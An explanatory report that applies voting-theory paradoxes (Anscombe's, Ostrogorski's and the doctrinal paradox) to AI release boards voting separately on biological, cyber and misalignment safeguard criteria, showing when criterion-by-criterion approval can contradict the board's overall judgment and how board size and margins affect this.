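# Can a safety board that votes criterion by criterion approve an AI model most of its members would reject?

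## How separate votes on safety criteria can contradict the board's overall judgment

Before a company gives the public access to a new advanced AI model, someone has to decide whether the model is safe enough. This release decision is a single yes or no, but the evidence for it comes in parts because a model can do harm in largely unrelated ways. It might help someone with little training make a biological weapon, find and exploit flaws in computer systems, or pursue aims its developers never intended, which researchers call misalignment. A filter that blocks questions about growing pathogens does not protect against misalignment, so a developer needs separate safeguards and has to judge each one on its own evidence.

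In this report, a release board is any group that decides whether to approve an AI model for release, whether it is part of the developer or oversees it, and a criterion is a yes-or-no safety question the board considers. The board can decide each criterion separately by majority vote, or it can vote once on the model as a whole. The two methods can give opposite answers even when every member votes honestly. The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe described the underlying problem in 1976 in the context of legislation and democratic government, and voting theorists have studied it since.

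OpenAI's documents suggest what the criteria might be. Under the April 2025 text of its *Preparedness Framework*, the company does not deploy a model that reaches a "High" capability threshold until it has sufficiently minimized the associated risks. For a model that reaches a "Critical" threshold, it also requires safeguards during development. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was rewriting the framework by August 2026. OpenAI still applied the Critical threshold in September, when *Path to Astra* announced that its model Astra had crossed it for cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step. The announcement has separate headings for robustness against cyber abuse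 and for alignment and monitoring. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) also names misuse and misalignment as two things to guard against once people outside the company have a model. The law partly determines which risks OpenAI assesses. Assessments under its *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) cover the catastrophic risks in California's statute on frontier AI and the systemic risks in the EU AI Act.

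Turning headings like these into questions that a board could vote on takes some simplification. Three will do:

- Do the safeguards against biological misuse suffice?
- Do the safeguards against cyber misuse suffice?
- Do the safeguards against misalignment suffice?

Members answer yes to pass the model on a criterion and no to fail it. The answers are independent, meaning any combination of them makes sense.

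### Three ways to decide

After discussing the evidence, the board could use one of three rules to turn its members' opinions into a decision. Under a **gate rule**, the members vote on each criterion, and the board approves the release if every criterion wins a majority and blocks it otherwise. Under a **count rule**, the members cast the same votes, but the board approves the release if more than half of the criteria win majorities. In an **overall vote**, the members vote once on whether to release the model, all things considered.

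If the biological and cyber criteria win majorities and the misalignment criterion does not, the gate rule blocks the release, but the count rule allows it because two of the three criteria passed. Much of the voting theory is about rules like the count rule, although it looks lax for a safety decision and a developer would probably struggle to defend it in public. *On Anscombe's Paradox and Related Topics* (Ouambo Kamdem, 2020) compares two ways for voters to adopt a political platform of several proposals. They can vote once on the whole platform, or they can vote on each proposal and adopt the platform if most of them pass. Courts with several judges face a similar choice. As Kornhauser and Sager (2004) explain, the judges can vote on each issue in a case and assemble the outcome from the results, or they can vote on the case as a whole.

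The gate rule is the stricter of the two criterion-by-criterion rules, because the count rule approves every model that the gate rule approves. Even so, the gate rule is not always too cautious when it departs from the majority's overall judgment. It can approve a model that most members would reject.

### Five members and three criteria

Suppose a five-member board votes on three criteria. Members 1, 2 and 3 each think the model passes only one criterion, a different one for each member. Members 4 and 5 think it passes all three.

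| | Biological | Cyber | Misalignment | Criteria failed | Overall verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | pass | fail | fail | 2 of 3 | reject |
| Member 2 | fail | pass | fail | 2 of 3 | reject |
| Member 3 | fail | fail | pass | 2 of 3 | reject |
| Member 4 | pass | pass | pass | 0 of 3 | release |
| Member 5 | pass | pass | pass | 0 of 3 | release |
| **Board** | **passes 3–2** | **passes 3–2** | **passes 3–2** | | **rejects 3–2** |

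In the columns, members 1, 4 and 5 vote that the model meets the biological criterion, members 2, 4 and 5 that it meets the cyber criterion, and members 3, 4 and 5 that it meets the misalignment criterion. Each criterion has a majority, so both the gate rule and the count rule approve the release.

The rows show that three of the five members think the model fails two of the three criteria. The last column assumes that members reject a model if they think it fails more than half of the criteria, though members who reject a model over a single failure would reach the same verdict here. In an overall vote, the board would reject the model 3 to 2.

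This standard table appears in *Condorcet Winners and Anscombe's Paradox Under Weighted Binary Voting* (Baharav, Constantinescu and Wattenhofer, 2025), with +1 and −1 in place of "pass" and "fail". The paper assumes that voters support a package of decisions only if they agree with more than half of it. Members 1, 2 and 3 therefore vote down the package that the column majorities produce. The paper then considers a vote on the opposite package, which for the release board is a finding that the model fails all three criteria. That package wins 3 to 2, although nobody on the board believes it. The three members who vote for it each think one of the safeguards is fine, but they prefer it to the finding that everything passes because they disagree with it on one criterion instead of two.

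*Computing the Best Policy That Survives a Vote* (Constantinescu and Wattenhofer, 2023) also uses the example of a boardroom. The directors list every member's view on every issue, then look for a policy that follows the majority on as many issues as possible and that the board as a whole can accept. With these five voters, no policy can fully meet both aims, because three of them oppose the policy that follows the majority on every issue.

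The table holds fifteen judgments, nine passes and six fails. Three members gave two fails each, just enough for each of them to reject the model overall. But each criterion received only two fails, one short of the three needed to reject it, so the board passes the model on every criterion. Members 4 and 5 gave six of the nine passes, and each of those passes helps a criterion reach a majority. In an overall vote, a member who gives three passes still has only one vote for release, the same as a member who gives two.

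Much the same thing happens when a party wins several districts narrowly and loses others by large margins. Constantinescu and Wattenhofer treat the columns as three seats in a government, contested by two parties. If the voters fill the seats one at a time, one party wins each seat by 3 votes to 2, but three of the five voters prefer the other party when a single party must hold the whole government.

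A majority of the board can think the model fails even more than two criteria out of three while every criterion still passes. In Constantinescu and Wattenhofer's general version, each issue has one voter who approves only that issue, and the remaining voters, one fewer than the number of issues, approve everything. For five criteria, that means a board of nine, with five members who each approve a different criterion and four who approve all five. Each criterion passes 5 to 4, even though five of the nine members think the model fails four of the five criteria.

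Separate votes can also reject a model that most members think meets most of the criteria. In an example from the mathematics magazine Plus, five people vote on whether to decorate the house, tidy the garden and buy a television. All three ideas lose, 3 to 2, yet three of the five people each favored two of them. On a release board, this would be a model that fails every criterion by one vote although most members think it passes two out of three. Whether rejecting it is a mistake depends on how much a single failure should count, but for a safety board this outcome is less alarming than approving a model most members would reject.

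### Anscombe's paradox

Anscombe's *On Frustration of the Majority by Fulfilment of the Majority's Will* (*Analysis*, 1976) concludes that the majority can get its way on every issue while most people are on the losing side of most issues. Brian Davies, reviewing the reprint in Anscombe's *Collected Philosophical Papers, Volume III* (1981), thought the point should be broadcast on the BBC News.

Anscombe argued that this result makes possible "a certain technique of tyranny". A ruler introduces measures one at a time, each with the real support of a majority and each harming only a minority. But nearly everyone belongs to several minorities, such as tenants, motorists or members of a particular church. By choosing the measures well, the ruler can eventually harm anyone who is not a supporter, while truthfully claiming democratic backing for every measure. Anscombe added that the same harm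 can happen in an ordinary democracy without anyone intending it.

The contradiction in the five-by-three table can arise when five people vote in good faith on a sensible list of questions and their opinions happen to split in an unlucky way. It doesn't require a tyrant, who on a release board would be someone who chooses the criteria to influence the result.

The losing voters in Anscombe's case, though, are made worse off because the measures go against their interests, while member 1 of the release board loses nothing personally when the cyber criterion passes. That member judged whether some safeguards work, and one colleague agreed and three did not. Most of the people a bad release would hurt are not on the board. The complaint against the gate rule must therefore be that the board has released a model which most of the people appointed to judge it think unsafe, rather than that the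 rule treats members 1, 2 and 3 unfairly.

The five-by-three table is a later illustration, which Constantinescu and Wattenhofer credit to a source other than Anscombe. According to Wagner's *Avoiding Anscombe's paradox* (1984), Anscombe first noticed that under majority rule, a majority of voters can disagree with most of the outcomes. *The Price of Majority Support* (2022) defines the paradox as more than half the voters disagreeing with the majority's decision on more than half the topics.

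Ouambo Kamdem builds the same definition in steps, which makes it easier to check against a table. Suppose there are *n* voters and *m* questions.

1. The majority decision on a question is yes if more than *n*/2 voters say yes, and no otherwise.
2. A voter is frustrated on a question if that voter's answer differs from the majority decision.
3. A voter is frustrated overall if this happens on more than *m*/2 of the questions.
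4. Anscombe's paradox occurs if more than *n*/2 of the voters are frustrated overall.

The release board has five members (*n* = 5) and votes on three criteria (*m* = 3). The majority votes "pass" on each criterion. Members 1, 2 and 3 each disagree with the majority on two of the three criteria, so all three are frustrated overall. They make up a majority of the board, so the paradox occurs.

Some works define the paradox slightly more loosely. Baharav and colleagues say it occurs when more voters oppose the package of majority decisions than support it, and they let voters who agree with exactly half of the package abstain. With an even number of criteria, some members may abstain, so the paradox can occur under this definition even if the opponents are not a majority of all members. With three criteria, nobody can agree with exactly half, so the two definitions are equivalent.

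Anscombe's paradox is defined by how often voters lose, so it can occur without a model being wrongly approved. In one of Ouambo Kamdem's examples, six voters decide three proposals, and a tie counts as a rejection. Two voters say yes to everything, two say yes only to the second proposal, one says yes only to the first, and one only to the third. The second proposal passes, 4 to 2, and the other two fail on ties. Four of the six voters are on the losing side twice, so the paradox occurs. If the proposals are safety criteria, both the gate rule and the count rule block the model. This is the decision most members want, since four of the six think the model fails two of the three criteria and would reject it in an overall vote.

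The reverse can happen under the count rule. Suppose member 1 passes the model only on the biological criterion, member 2 only on the cyber criterion, and member 3 on none, while members 4 and 5 pass it on both of those criteria but fail it on misalignment. Two of the three criteria win majorities, so the count rule approves the model, even though members 1, 2 and 3 would all reject it. Only member 3 is on the losing side more than once, so this is not a case of Anscombe's paradox. Ouambo Kamdem uses the name "Ostrogorski's paradox" for a clash between the count rule and an overall vote, though Baharav and colleagues use it more broadly.

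When the gate rule approves a model, every criterion has passed, so the criteria on which a member lost are the ones that member thinks the model fails. Most members therefore lost on most criteria exactly when most members think the model fails most criteria. This makes Anscombe's paradox the right tool for studying approvals under the gate rule, at least as long as members reject a model only when they think it fails most of the criteria.

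### Why nobody has voted inconsistently

Every member's judgment in this table is coherent, and the tally in each column is correct. Member 1, for example, thinks two of the three safeguards are inadequate and would not release the model. The board's secretary could truthfully write in the minutes both that a majority found each safeguard adequate and that a majority found most of the safeguards inadequate.

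The two sentences are consistent because the majority that accepts one criterion can be made up of different people from the majority that accepts another. They sound contradictory because it is easy to take "a majority" to mean the same group each time. As a reader commented on *Individual Rationality Needn’t Generalize to Rational Consensus*, a forum post about the courtroom version of the problem, "It's a different majority every time." Here, only members 4 and 5 belong to all three majorities. Most members can accept the biological safeguards, most the cyber safeguards and most the misalignment safeguards without most members accepting all three, or even two of the three. Counting the votes on each criterion separately discards the information about which votes came from the same person, and an overall verdict depends on that information.

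Ouambo Kamdem reports Lagerspetz's example of a hypothetical poll that found majority support for each government decision, but also found that a majority of citizens complained that most decisions went against their will. Both findings could be right, though people would probably think the pollsters had made a mistake.

Ouambo Kamdem also suggests that the paradox is mainly about resentment over a series of decisions, and less about inconsistency in the outcome. This seems fair for a parliament. If it passes a road bill, a school bill and a tax bill, and most members dislike two of the three, members may resent the results, but there is no further decision for the three votes to contradict. A release board is in a worse position because its votes on the criteria together decide whether to release the model, and the members have their own views on that question. Kornhauser and Sager found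 the same difficulty in courts, where each judge's reasons can support that judge's preferred outcome, yet it may be logically impossible to reconcile the reasons and the outcome of the court as a whole.

### What a real case would need

The arithmetic in the table shows that the conflict is possible. It can happen on an actual release board only if four conditions hold at once.

1. **Several members vote on each criterion.** If a team of biologists alone signs off on the biological safeguards, and a security team alone on the cyber safeguards, then there are no board majorities on the criteria to begin with. Such a process can go wrong, but in other ways.

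2. **The results of those votes fix the decision.** If they are only advice, whoever receives the advice can look at the whole table, see three members out of five against the model, and refuse. Under the 2025 text of the *Preparedness Framework*, for instance, an internal group of OpenAI leaders makes recommendations on safeguards, and the company's leadership can approve or reject them.

3. **Members also hold overall verdicts of their own.** This is less obvious than it sounds. Suppose member 1 is a biologist who voted to fail the cyber safeguards without much confidence. On learning that three colleagues disagree, member 1 may reasonably defer to them, and may end up content with the release. A member who was only ever asked about the criteria may not have formed an overall verdict at all. And if members do have verdicts but nobody asks for them, the conflict is real and leaves no trace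 in the minutes.

4. **The votes fall in the required pattern.** The criteria have to pass by margins thin enough, and the objections have to be spread widely enough, for most members to object to most of the criteria without sinking any of them. In the five-by-three table the balance is very fine. Suppose again that members reject a model only if it fails most of the criteria in their view. Change any one of the nine passes to a fail, and that criterion loses, so the gate rule blocks the model. Change any one of the six fails to a pass, and one of the three objectors comes round, so the overall vote goes 3 to 2 for release. Whichever of the fifteen entries changes, the gate rule and the overall vote agree again.

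## What it means for a member to reject a model on balance

Suppose a board member thinks the safeguards against biological and cyber misuse are adequate but those against misalignment are not. Asked for an overall verdict, this member might vote for release because the model passes two of the three criteria, or against it because the model fails one. The member might instead weigh the criteria by how much each matters to them, or add up the separate risks and judge how likely a disaster of any kind is. All four methods can conflict with the gate rule, but under different patterns of opinion, and the last can conflict with it even when the members agree about everything.

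### Failing most of the criteria

Under the **most-criteria standard**, a member rejects the release if they judge that the model fails more than half of the criteria. Anscombe's paradox uses this standard. In the five-by-three table, members 1, 2 and 3 meet it with two fails each, the minimum required.

This is an odd standard for a safety decision, because the member described above would have to vote for release however bad the misalignment safeguards seemed. The verdict also depends on how many criteria are on the list. Suppose the five-member board adds criteria for privacy and medical advice, and everyone thinks the model passes both. Members 1, 2 and 3 now each pass it on three criteria out of five, so they vote for release. The vote changes from 3–2 against the model to 5–0 in favor, although nobody has changed their mind about biological misuse, cyber misuse or misalignment.

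Voting theorists still have a good reason to use this standard. They mostly have in mind voters who face a package of unrelated proposals, and a voter who wants two of the three may well prefer the package to its opposite. *The Price of Majority Support* assumes that the issues are independent, and contrasts this with judgment aggregation, the study of how groups combine opinions on questions that may be logically connected. A release board has features of both, since its criteria are independent of one another but the release decision is supposed to follow from them.

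### Failing any criterion

Under the **all-criteria standard**, a member rejects the release if they think the model fails even one criterion. Three members and two criteria are then enough for the board to approve a release that most members reject.

| | Biological | Cyber | Overall verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | pass | pass | release |
| Member 2 | pass | fail | reject |
| Member 3 | fail | pass | reject |
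| **Board** | **passes 2–1** | **passes 2–1** | **rejects 2–1** |

The board approves this model under the gate rule but rejects it in an overall vote. This is the **doctrinal paradox**, in which majority votes on the separate conditions imply one conclusion while a majority of members hold the opposite one.

With a third criterion, the gate rule can approve a model that every member of the board would reject. This happens if one of three members would fail the model only on biological misuse, another only on cyber misuse and the third only on misalignment, because each criterion then passes 2 to 1. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, give a similar example in which three employees decide whether to give up a pay rise to buy a guard against electrocution. They agree to do it only if the danger is serious, the guard would work and the loss of pay is bearable. Each employee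 doubts a different condition, so each condition wins 2 to 1, yet all three oppose the sacrifice. List and Pettit explain that only people who belong to every one of the majorities support the conclusion. Member 1 is the only such person in the two-criteria table, and there is none in the three-criteria case.

If every member holds the all-criteria standard, the gate rule can approve a model that most of them want to block, but it can never block one that most of them want to release. Members who would release a model must think it passes every criterion, so if they are a majority, every criterion has a majority and the gate rule approves the model. *A general method for deciding about logically constrained issues* (2010) makes the same observation about a jury that votes on the elements of a crime.

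*The Common Structure of Paradoxes in Aggregation Theory* (Grandi, 2014) gives a more general reason for this. If every member's answers to a set of yes-or-no questions satisfy a logical condition, the majority's answers will also satisfy it, provided the condition breaks down into parts that each involve at most two of the questions. "If the model may be released, the biological safeguards suffice" involves only two, so the majority's answers will satisfy it whenever every member's do. The majorities in the table violate the condition "If the biological and the cyber safeguards both suffice, the model may be released," which involves three questions and cannot be broken down further.

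Rewording the criteria as dangers makes no difference. The board could ask whether a serious biological risk remains and whether a serious cyber risk remains, and block the model if the answer to either is yes. If the members hold the same opinions as before, they vote 2 to 1 on each question that no such risk remains, even though two of the three believe that some serious risk does. Pettit (2001), in *Deliberative Democracy and the Discursive Dilemma*, treats this as a second version of the problem, in which any one reason is enough for the conclusion. Pettit also mentions decisions that require any two of three reasons, which come close to the most-criteria standard, but sets them aside.

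### From courts to groups in general

The doctrinal paradox comes from the work of two American legal scholars, Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager, on courts with several judges. In *Unpacking the Court* (1986), they argued that a court will be consistent from case to case if each of its judges is, but that its coherence also depends on how well the judges' ideas of coherence match. According to Mongin's *The Doctrinal Paradox, the Discursive Dilemma, and Logical Aggregation Theory* (2012), the paradox first appeared in a 1992 article by Kornhauser alone, though later writers often credit the 1986 article. Mongin says it became central in Kornhauser and Sager's *The One and the Many* (1993), which compared issue-by-issue voting in appeal courts with voting on the outcome.

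The standard example is a lawsuit over a broken contract. The defendant has to pay if there was a valid contract and the defendant broke it. One judge accepts both points, another accepts only that the contract was valid, and the third accepts only that the defendant's conduct would have broken it. Each point has a 2 to 1 majority, but only one judge would make the defendant pay. Mongin notes that Kornhauser and Sager invented this case because the real ones they examined were too intricate to be striking.

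The name refers to legal doctrine, which determines which issues a case raises and what result follows from each combination of answers. A release board has something like a doctrine if its written policy lists the criteria and requires a model to pass all of them. Without such a policy, members have to decide for themselves how the criteria bear on the release.

Pettit renamed the problem the "discursive dilemma" because it can affect any group that bases its decisions on reasons, whether or not law is involved. He preferred "dilemma" because the problem is not strictly a paradox. The group must either follow the majority on the conclusion and contradict its own findings, or follow its findings and adopt a conclusion that most members reject. A release board is much like one of List and Pettit's examples, a promotions committee that must judge whether a candidate is formally qualified, has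 enough experience and would get on with colleagues. Grandi mentions earlier versions of the idea by Vacca in 1922 and Guilbaud in 1952.

List and Pettit went on to prove that the trouble is not peculiar to majority voting. They considered every possible rule for turning the members' judgments into judgments of the group, and asked for a rule that

- works for any combination of opinions, as long as each member's own opinions are complete and consistent,
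- gives every member the same influence,
- treats every statement in the same way, and
- always produces a complete and consistent set of group judgments.

No such rule exists if the statements include two independent claims and the claim that both are true. The two-criteria table is enough to prove this for three members. A rule that treats members and statements alike can depend only on how many members accept a statement. In the table, two members accept that the biological safeguards suffice, two that the cyber safeguards suffice, one that both suffice, and two that they do not both suffice.

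Suppose two supporters out of three are enough for the group to accept a statement. The group then accepts that each set of safeguards suffices and also that they do not both suffice, which is a contradiction. Now suppose two supporters are not enough. The group cannot accept that the biological safeguards suffice, so it must accept that they do not, a claim with only one supporter. One supporter must therefore be enough. But one member thinks both sets suffice, so the group must accept that too, which contradicts its conclusion about the biological safeguards.

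The theorem does not apply to the gate rule, because the rule treats the statements differently. Members vote on each criterion but not on whether the model passes them all. The board works that out from the results of the votes. Its findings are always consistent, but they can differ from what most members believe about the release.

Mongin uses this point to separate two ideas that most of the literature treats as one. The discursive dilemma is a contradiction within one set of majority judgments that includes a judgment on the conclusion. The doctrinal paradox is a difference between the results of two procedures. A board that uses the gate rule never votes on the conclusion, so its records contain no contradiction, and the doctrinal paradox describes its situation better.

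### Weighing the criteria differently

Members may also think some criteria matter more than others. Suppose each member divides 100 points between two criteria according to their importance, and rejects the model if the criteria it fails carry more than 50 points.

| | Biological | Cyber | Overall verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | fail (70 points) | pass (30 points) | reject |
| Member 2 | pass (30 points) | fail (70 points) | reject |
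| Member 3 | pass (50 points) | pass (50 points) | release |
| **Board** | **passes 2–1** | **passes 2–1** | **rejects 2–1** |

The passes and fails form the same pattern as in the doctrinal example, but these members do not think that every criterion is necessary. If member 1 had failed the model only on cyber misuse, the model would have lost 30 points, and member 1 would have voted for release. If everyone had given the two criteria equal weight, nobody would have rejected the model, because one failure would have lost it only half of the points, and rejection requires more than half. The conflict arises because members 1 and 2 disagree about which risk is more important, and each fails the model on the risk that matters more to them.

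Baharav and colleagues treat a full list of findings, one for each issue, as a package, and look for packages that would not lose a vote against the package that reverses every finding. If all voters use the same set of weights, at least one such package matches the majority finding on issues that carry more than half of the total weight. With as few as two different sets of weights, this guarantee disappears, and every package that passes the test may be very far from the majority findings.

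*The Many as One* (Kornhauser and Sager, 2004) gives an example that bears on whether members should be free to choose their own weights. Three friends are choosing between a bistro and a rib restaurant. Patricia and Lisa care only about the food, but Patricia thinks the bistro is better and Lisa prefers the ribs. Jane agrees with Lisa about the food but wants the bistro because it is around the corner. If the friends voted on reasons, they would decide 2 to 1 to choose by food quality and 2 to 1 that the ribs are better, so they would go to the rib restaurant. Yet two of the three want the bistro, and Kornhauser and Sager think they should obviously go there, since people do not owe their friends a justification for what they prefer.

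A judgment is different because it can be wrong by a standard outside the person who makes it. A board member who gives biological misuse 70 points probably believes it could kill more people than cyber misuse. Colleagues can ask for the evidence, and a good answer might change their weights. After that discussion, members may still disagree about some things, such as how to compare deaths with the loss of hospitals' computer systems. The developer could settle those questions in its policy before the board considers any particular model.

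### Adding up the risks

In the examples so far, members disagree about at least one criterion, but the last kind of conflict can arise even when they agree on every number.

Suppose a board has six criteria, each allowing at most a 3% chance of severe harm from one source, and its members will not accept more than a 10% chance of severe harm overall. (These figures are chosen for easy arithmetic, not as realistic safety limits.) Every member estimates the risk from each source at 2%, so the model passes all six criteria unanimously. If the risks are independent, the chance that none of the harms occurs is 0.98⁶, or about 88.6%, which leaves about an 11.4% chance of at least one. That is above the 10% limit, so every member would vote to reject the model as a whole.

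One person deciding alone would face the same conflict, so a better way of counting votes would not remove it. The individual limits are loose enough that a model can meet all of them and still exceed the overall limit. Six independent risks of 3% would each be within their own limits, but the combined risk would be 16.7%. To keep six equal risks within the overall limit, the board would have to limit each one to about 1.7%.

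The total also depends on how the risks are related. If all six harms would follow from a single event, such as the theft of the model, and could not happen without it, the overall risk would be 2%. If no two of them could happen together, it would be 12%. A board that votes on one criterion at a time is never prompted to ask which case is closer to the truth.

List and Pettit's theory does not cover this kind of case, because they define judgments as all-or-nothing, with no degrees of confidence. Kornhauser and Sager do consider degrees of confidence in *The Many as One*. In their example, three policymakers are deciding on a drastic cut in car emissions, which they think is justified only if severe warming is coming and new technology will not prevent it. Each condition wins 2 to 1, but only one policymaker accepts both, and that person is not very sure of either. After multiplying the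 two probabilities, even this policymaker doubts that both conditions hold. All three therefore vote against the cut, although the votes on the conditions support it.

A board member might be 70% confident that a model's biological safeguards suffice and, independently, 70% confident that its cyber safeguards do. This member passes the model on both criteria, but the chance that both sets of safeguards suffice is only 49%. If the member wants to approve only models whose safeguards will probably all suffice, the right vote is to reject this one, even though it passed every criterion.

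### Ostrogorski's paradox

**Ostrogorski's paradox** is often discussed alongside Anscombe's. Suppose two parties take opposite sides on every issue, and each voter chooses the party they agree with on more issues. The paradox occurs when one party wins although the other party's positions are more popular on most issues. Rae and Daudt named it in 1976 after Moise Ostrogorski, a Russian political sociologist who criticized political parties (Miller 2015, *Complexities of Majority Voting*).

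Miller uses a table like the five-by-three one to illustrate both paradoxes. If one party holds that the model passes every criterion and the other that it fails them all, the second party wins 3 to 2, just as the package of three fails did. Both paradoxes occur here, but Miller points out that either can occur without the other. This can happen when some criteria pass and others fail, because the voters who lost most of the separate votes may not be the ones who chose the winning party.

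Baharav and colleagues define Ostrogorski's paradox more broadly, as any case where the package of majority decisions would lose a vote to some other package. Anscombe's paradox is the special case where it would lose to its exact opposite. The board that added privacy and medical advice to its list faces Ostrogorski's paradox but not Anscombe's. Members 1, 2 and 3 each agree with the all-pass package on three of the five criteria, so they prefer it to the all-fail package. But they would each agree on four of the five with a package that failed the model on the original three criteria and passed it on the two new ones. That package would beat the all-pass package 3 to 2.

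In *Two aggregation paradoxes in social decision making*, Pigozzi (2005) distinguishes Ostrogorski's paradox from the doctrinal paradox by the kind of failure involved. The discursive dilemma, the general form of the doctrinal paradox, leaves the group with logically inconsistent judgments. In Ostrogorski's paradox, the result changes with the level at which the votes are counted, but no rule of logic requires the party with the more popular positions to win.

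When every criterion passes, any case of Anscombe's paradox is also a case of the doctrinal paradox. In Anscombe's paradox, most members are on the losing side on most criteria, which here means that they failed the model on those criteria. Failing it on even one is enough to reject it under the all-criteria standard, so most members would reject it. But a case of the doctrinal paradox need not be a case of Anscombe's. If three members each fail the model on a different one of three criteria, all three reject it under that standard, but each was on the losing side only once.

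### Which standard suits safety criteria

The main argument for treating every criterion as necessary is that safeguards address different risks, so even excellent protection against hacking does not protect people from a biological attack. The 2025 text of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* fits this view, since it made deployment of a highly capable model depend on sufficiently minimizing the associated risks. Necessary criteria also limit the damage from a bad estimate. If a low cyber risk can offset a high biological one, underestimating the cyber risk may be enough to get the model released.

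The argument for trade-offs is that a pass or a fail hides how close the model came to the limit. If each of the six criteria has a 3% limit, the gate rule approves a model with a 2% risk on every criterion, for a total risk of severe harm of 11.4%. It blocks a model with a 4% risk on one criterion and 0.5% on each of the other five, although that model's total risk is about 6.4%, little more than half as high. Kornhauser and Sager add that someone's overall judgment may rest on experience that the separate questions leave out, which would be a reason not to decide by a list of criteria alone.

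Which argument is stronger depends on why the developer set the limits. If 3% was only a rough way of dividing up an acceptable total, it makes little sense to block the second model. If the developer set the limit because a biological attack could kill far more people than the other harms, the board should reject a model that fails that criterion even if its total risk is low. A board can also limit both the risk on each criterion and the total, rejecting any model that fails a criterion or carries too much risk overall.

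Neither argument supports the most-criteria standard. People who want trade-offs care about the size of each risk, which a count of failures leaves out. The doctrinal paradox is therefore more relevant to a release board than Anscombe's paradox. Cases of Anscombe's paradox are the more alarming instances of the doctrinal paradox, because most members then think that most of the safeguards are inadequate.

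Members who have never discussed the standard for release may each apply a different one. Two of them could agree that the model passes on biological and cyber misuse and fails on misalignment, and still vote opposite ways on releasing it. In an overall vote, this would look like a disagreement about the model, when they disagree about the release policy.

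## How many members and criteria the conflict needs, and how likely it is

The doctrinal paradox can occur with three members and two criteria. Anscombe's paradox needs a larger table of votes, and some boards can never produce it.

### Counting the fails

Anscombe's paradox requires enough fail votes for most members to fail the model on most criteria, but few enough on each criterion that a majority still passes the model. On a small board, it may be impossible to meet both conditions.

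The paradox cannot occur on a board of three, four or six members, however many criteria the board uses. On a board of six, a criterion needs four passes, because a 3–3 tie is not a majority. Each criterion that passes therefore has at most two fails, so *m* such criteria have at most 2*m* fails in total. For the paradox, four members must each fail the model on more than *m*/2 criteria, which requires more than 2*m* fails. On a board of three, the maximum is *m* fails, but two objectors need more than *m*. On a board of four, the maximum is also *m*, but three objectors need more than 1.5*m*.

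The conflict can't occur with only two criteria, whatever the size of the board. A member who fails the model on more than half of them fails it on both, and if most members do that, the model loses the vote on both.

On a board of five, each criterion can pass with two fails, so *m* criteria can all pass with up to 2*m* fails. Three objectors must each fail the model on more than half the criteria, which takes more than 1.5*m* fails in total. Since fails come in whole numbers, the total can still exceed the limit. With three criteria, each objector needs two fails, and the total of six is exactly the limit. With four criteria, two fails are only half, so each objector needs three, and the total of nine exceeds the limit of eight. With five criteria, each objector still needs only three, and the total of nine is within the limit of ten.

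The same count works for any board with *n* members and *m* criteria. Let *M* be the smallest majority of the members, and let *F* be the smallest whole number above *m*/2. The *M* objectors need *M* × *F* fails in total, and the criteria can all still pass with at most *m* × (*n* − *M*) fails. The paradox is possible exactly when *M* × *F* ≤ *m* × (*n* − *M*). In that case, the first objector can fail the first *F* criteria, and each later objector can continue where the previous one stopped, returning to the top of the list after the last criterion.

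| Members | Most fails a passing criterion can have | Members needed to reject | Fewest criteria for the paradox | Larger numbers that do not work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 2 | impossible | |
| 4 | 1 | 3 | impossible | |
| 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| 6 | 2 | 4 | impossible | |
| 7 | 3 | 4 | 3 | none |
| 8 | 3 | 5 | 5 | 6 and 8 |
| 9 | 4 | 5 | 3 | none |
| 10 | 4 | 6 | 3 | 4 |

The paradox is harder to produce on boards with an even number of members because a majority there needs a margin of at least two votes. A tie-breaking vote removes this protection. Suppose members 1, 2 and 3 from the five-by-three table sit on a board of four with a chair who passes the model on every criterion. Each criterion ties 2–2, the chair breaks each tie in favor, and the gate rule approves a model that three of the four members would reject. The chair's vote and tie-break together have the same effect as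 the votes of members 4 and 5 in the table. In general, an even board that counts ties as passes behaves like the odd board with one more member. Boards of six and eight then need only three criteria, and a board of four can have the paradox with three criteria but not with four.

A similar table in Ouambo Kamdem's thesis lists the paradox as possible for four and six voters. The thesis counts a tie as a rejection, so those entries depend on proposals rejected by tied votes. Swapping passes and fails turns these rejections into approvals by a casting vote. The two tables agree for boards with an odd number of members, where ties cannot occur.

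*On constructing a generalized ostrogorski paradox* (Deb and Kelsey, 1987) gives necessary and sufficient conditions on the numbers of voters and issues for the paradox to be possible. In Constantinescu and Wattenhofer's summary, it is always possible unless one of the two numbers is small. By the count above, it is possible for any board with at least nine members and at least five criteria.

Two criteria are enough for a board of six to approve a model that most of its members would reject, so avoiding this conflict is not a good reason to appoint six members. Under the all-criteria standard, a member who fails the model on one criterion rejects it. Four members must reject it to form a majority, which takes at least four fail votes, and each criterion can receive two and still pass. By the same count, two criteria are enough for every board of three or more members except a board of four,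 which needs three.

### The three-fourths rule

On a larger board, the size of the majorities can still rule the paradox out. Wagner (1983), in *Anscombe's paradox and the rule of three-fourths*, gave a simple test. If the winning side has at least three-fourths of the votes, averaged over all the questions, the paradox cannot occur. The proof is short:

1. Suppose the paradox does occur. More than half of the members are then on the losing side on more than half of the criteria.
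2. Those losing votes alone make up more than a half of a half, or a quarter, of all the votes cast.
3. The winning sides therefore have less than three-fourths of the votes on average.

When the gate rule approves a model, the winning votes are the passes, so the test only requires counting passes. The five-by-three table has 9 passes out of 15 votes, or 60%. Only the average matters, so one criterion can pass narrowly if the others pass by wide enough margins. For example, votes of 3–2, 4–1 and 5–0 average 80%, which is high enough to rule out the conflict.

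The paradox does not always occur when the average is below three-fourths, and for a short list that threshold is higher than necessary. With three criteria, an objector who fails most of them fails at least two. Since the paradox requires most members to be objectors, more than a third of all votes must be fails, so an average of two-thirds is enough to exclude it. On longer lists, the paradox can occur at higher averages. In an example from *The Price of Majority Support*, nine people vote on seven topics, and five of them disagree with most of the results even though 39 of the 63 votes, or 62%, are on the winning side.

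*Avoiding Anscombe's paradox* generalizes the rule to any two fractions α and β. If the winning sides average at least 1 − αβ of the voters, then at most a fraction β of the voters can lose on more than a fraction α of the questions. The proof is the same, with α and β in place of the two halves. If a developer wanted to be sure that at most a quarter of its board thought the model failed most of the criteria, the winning sides would have to average at least 1 − 1/8, or 87.5%, of the board.

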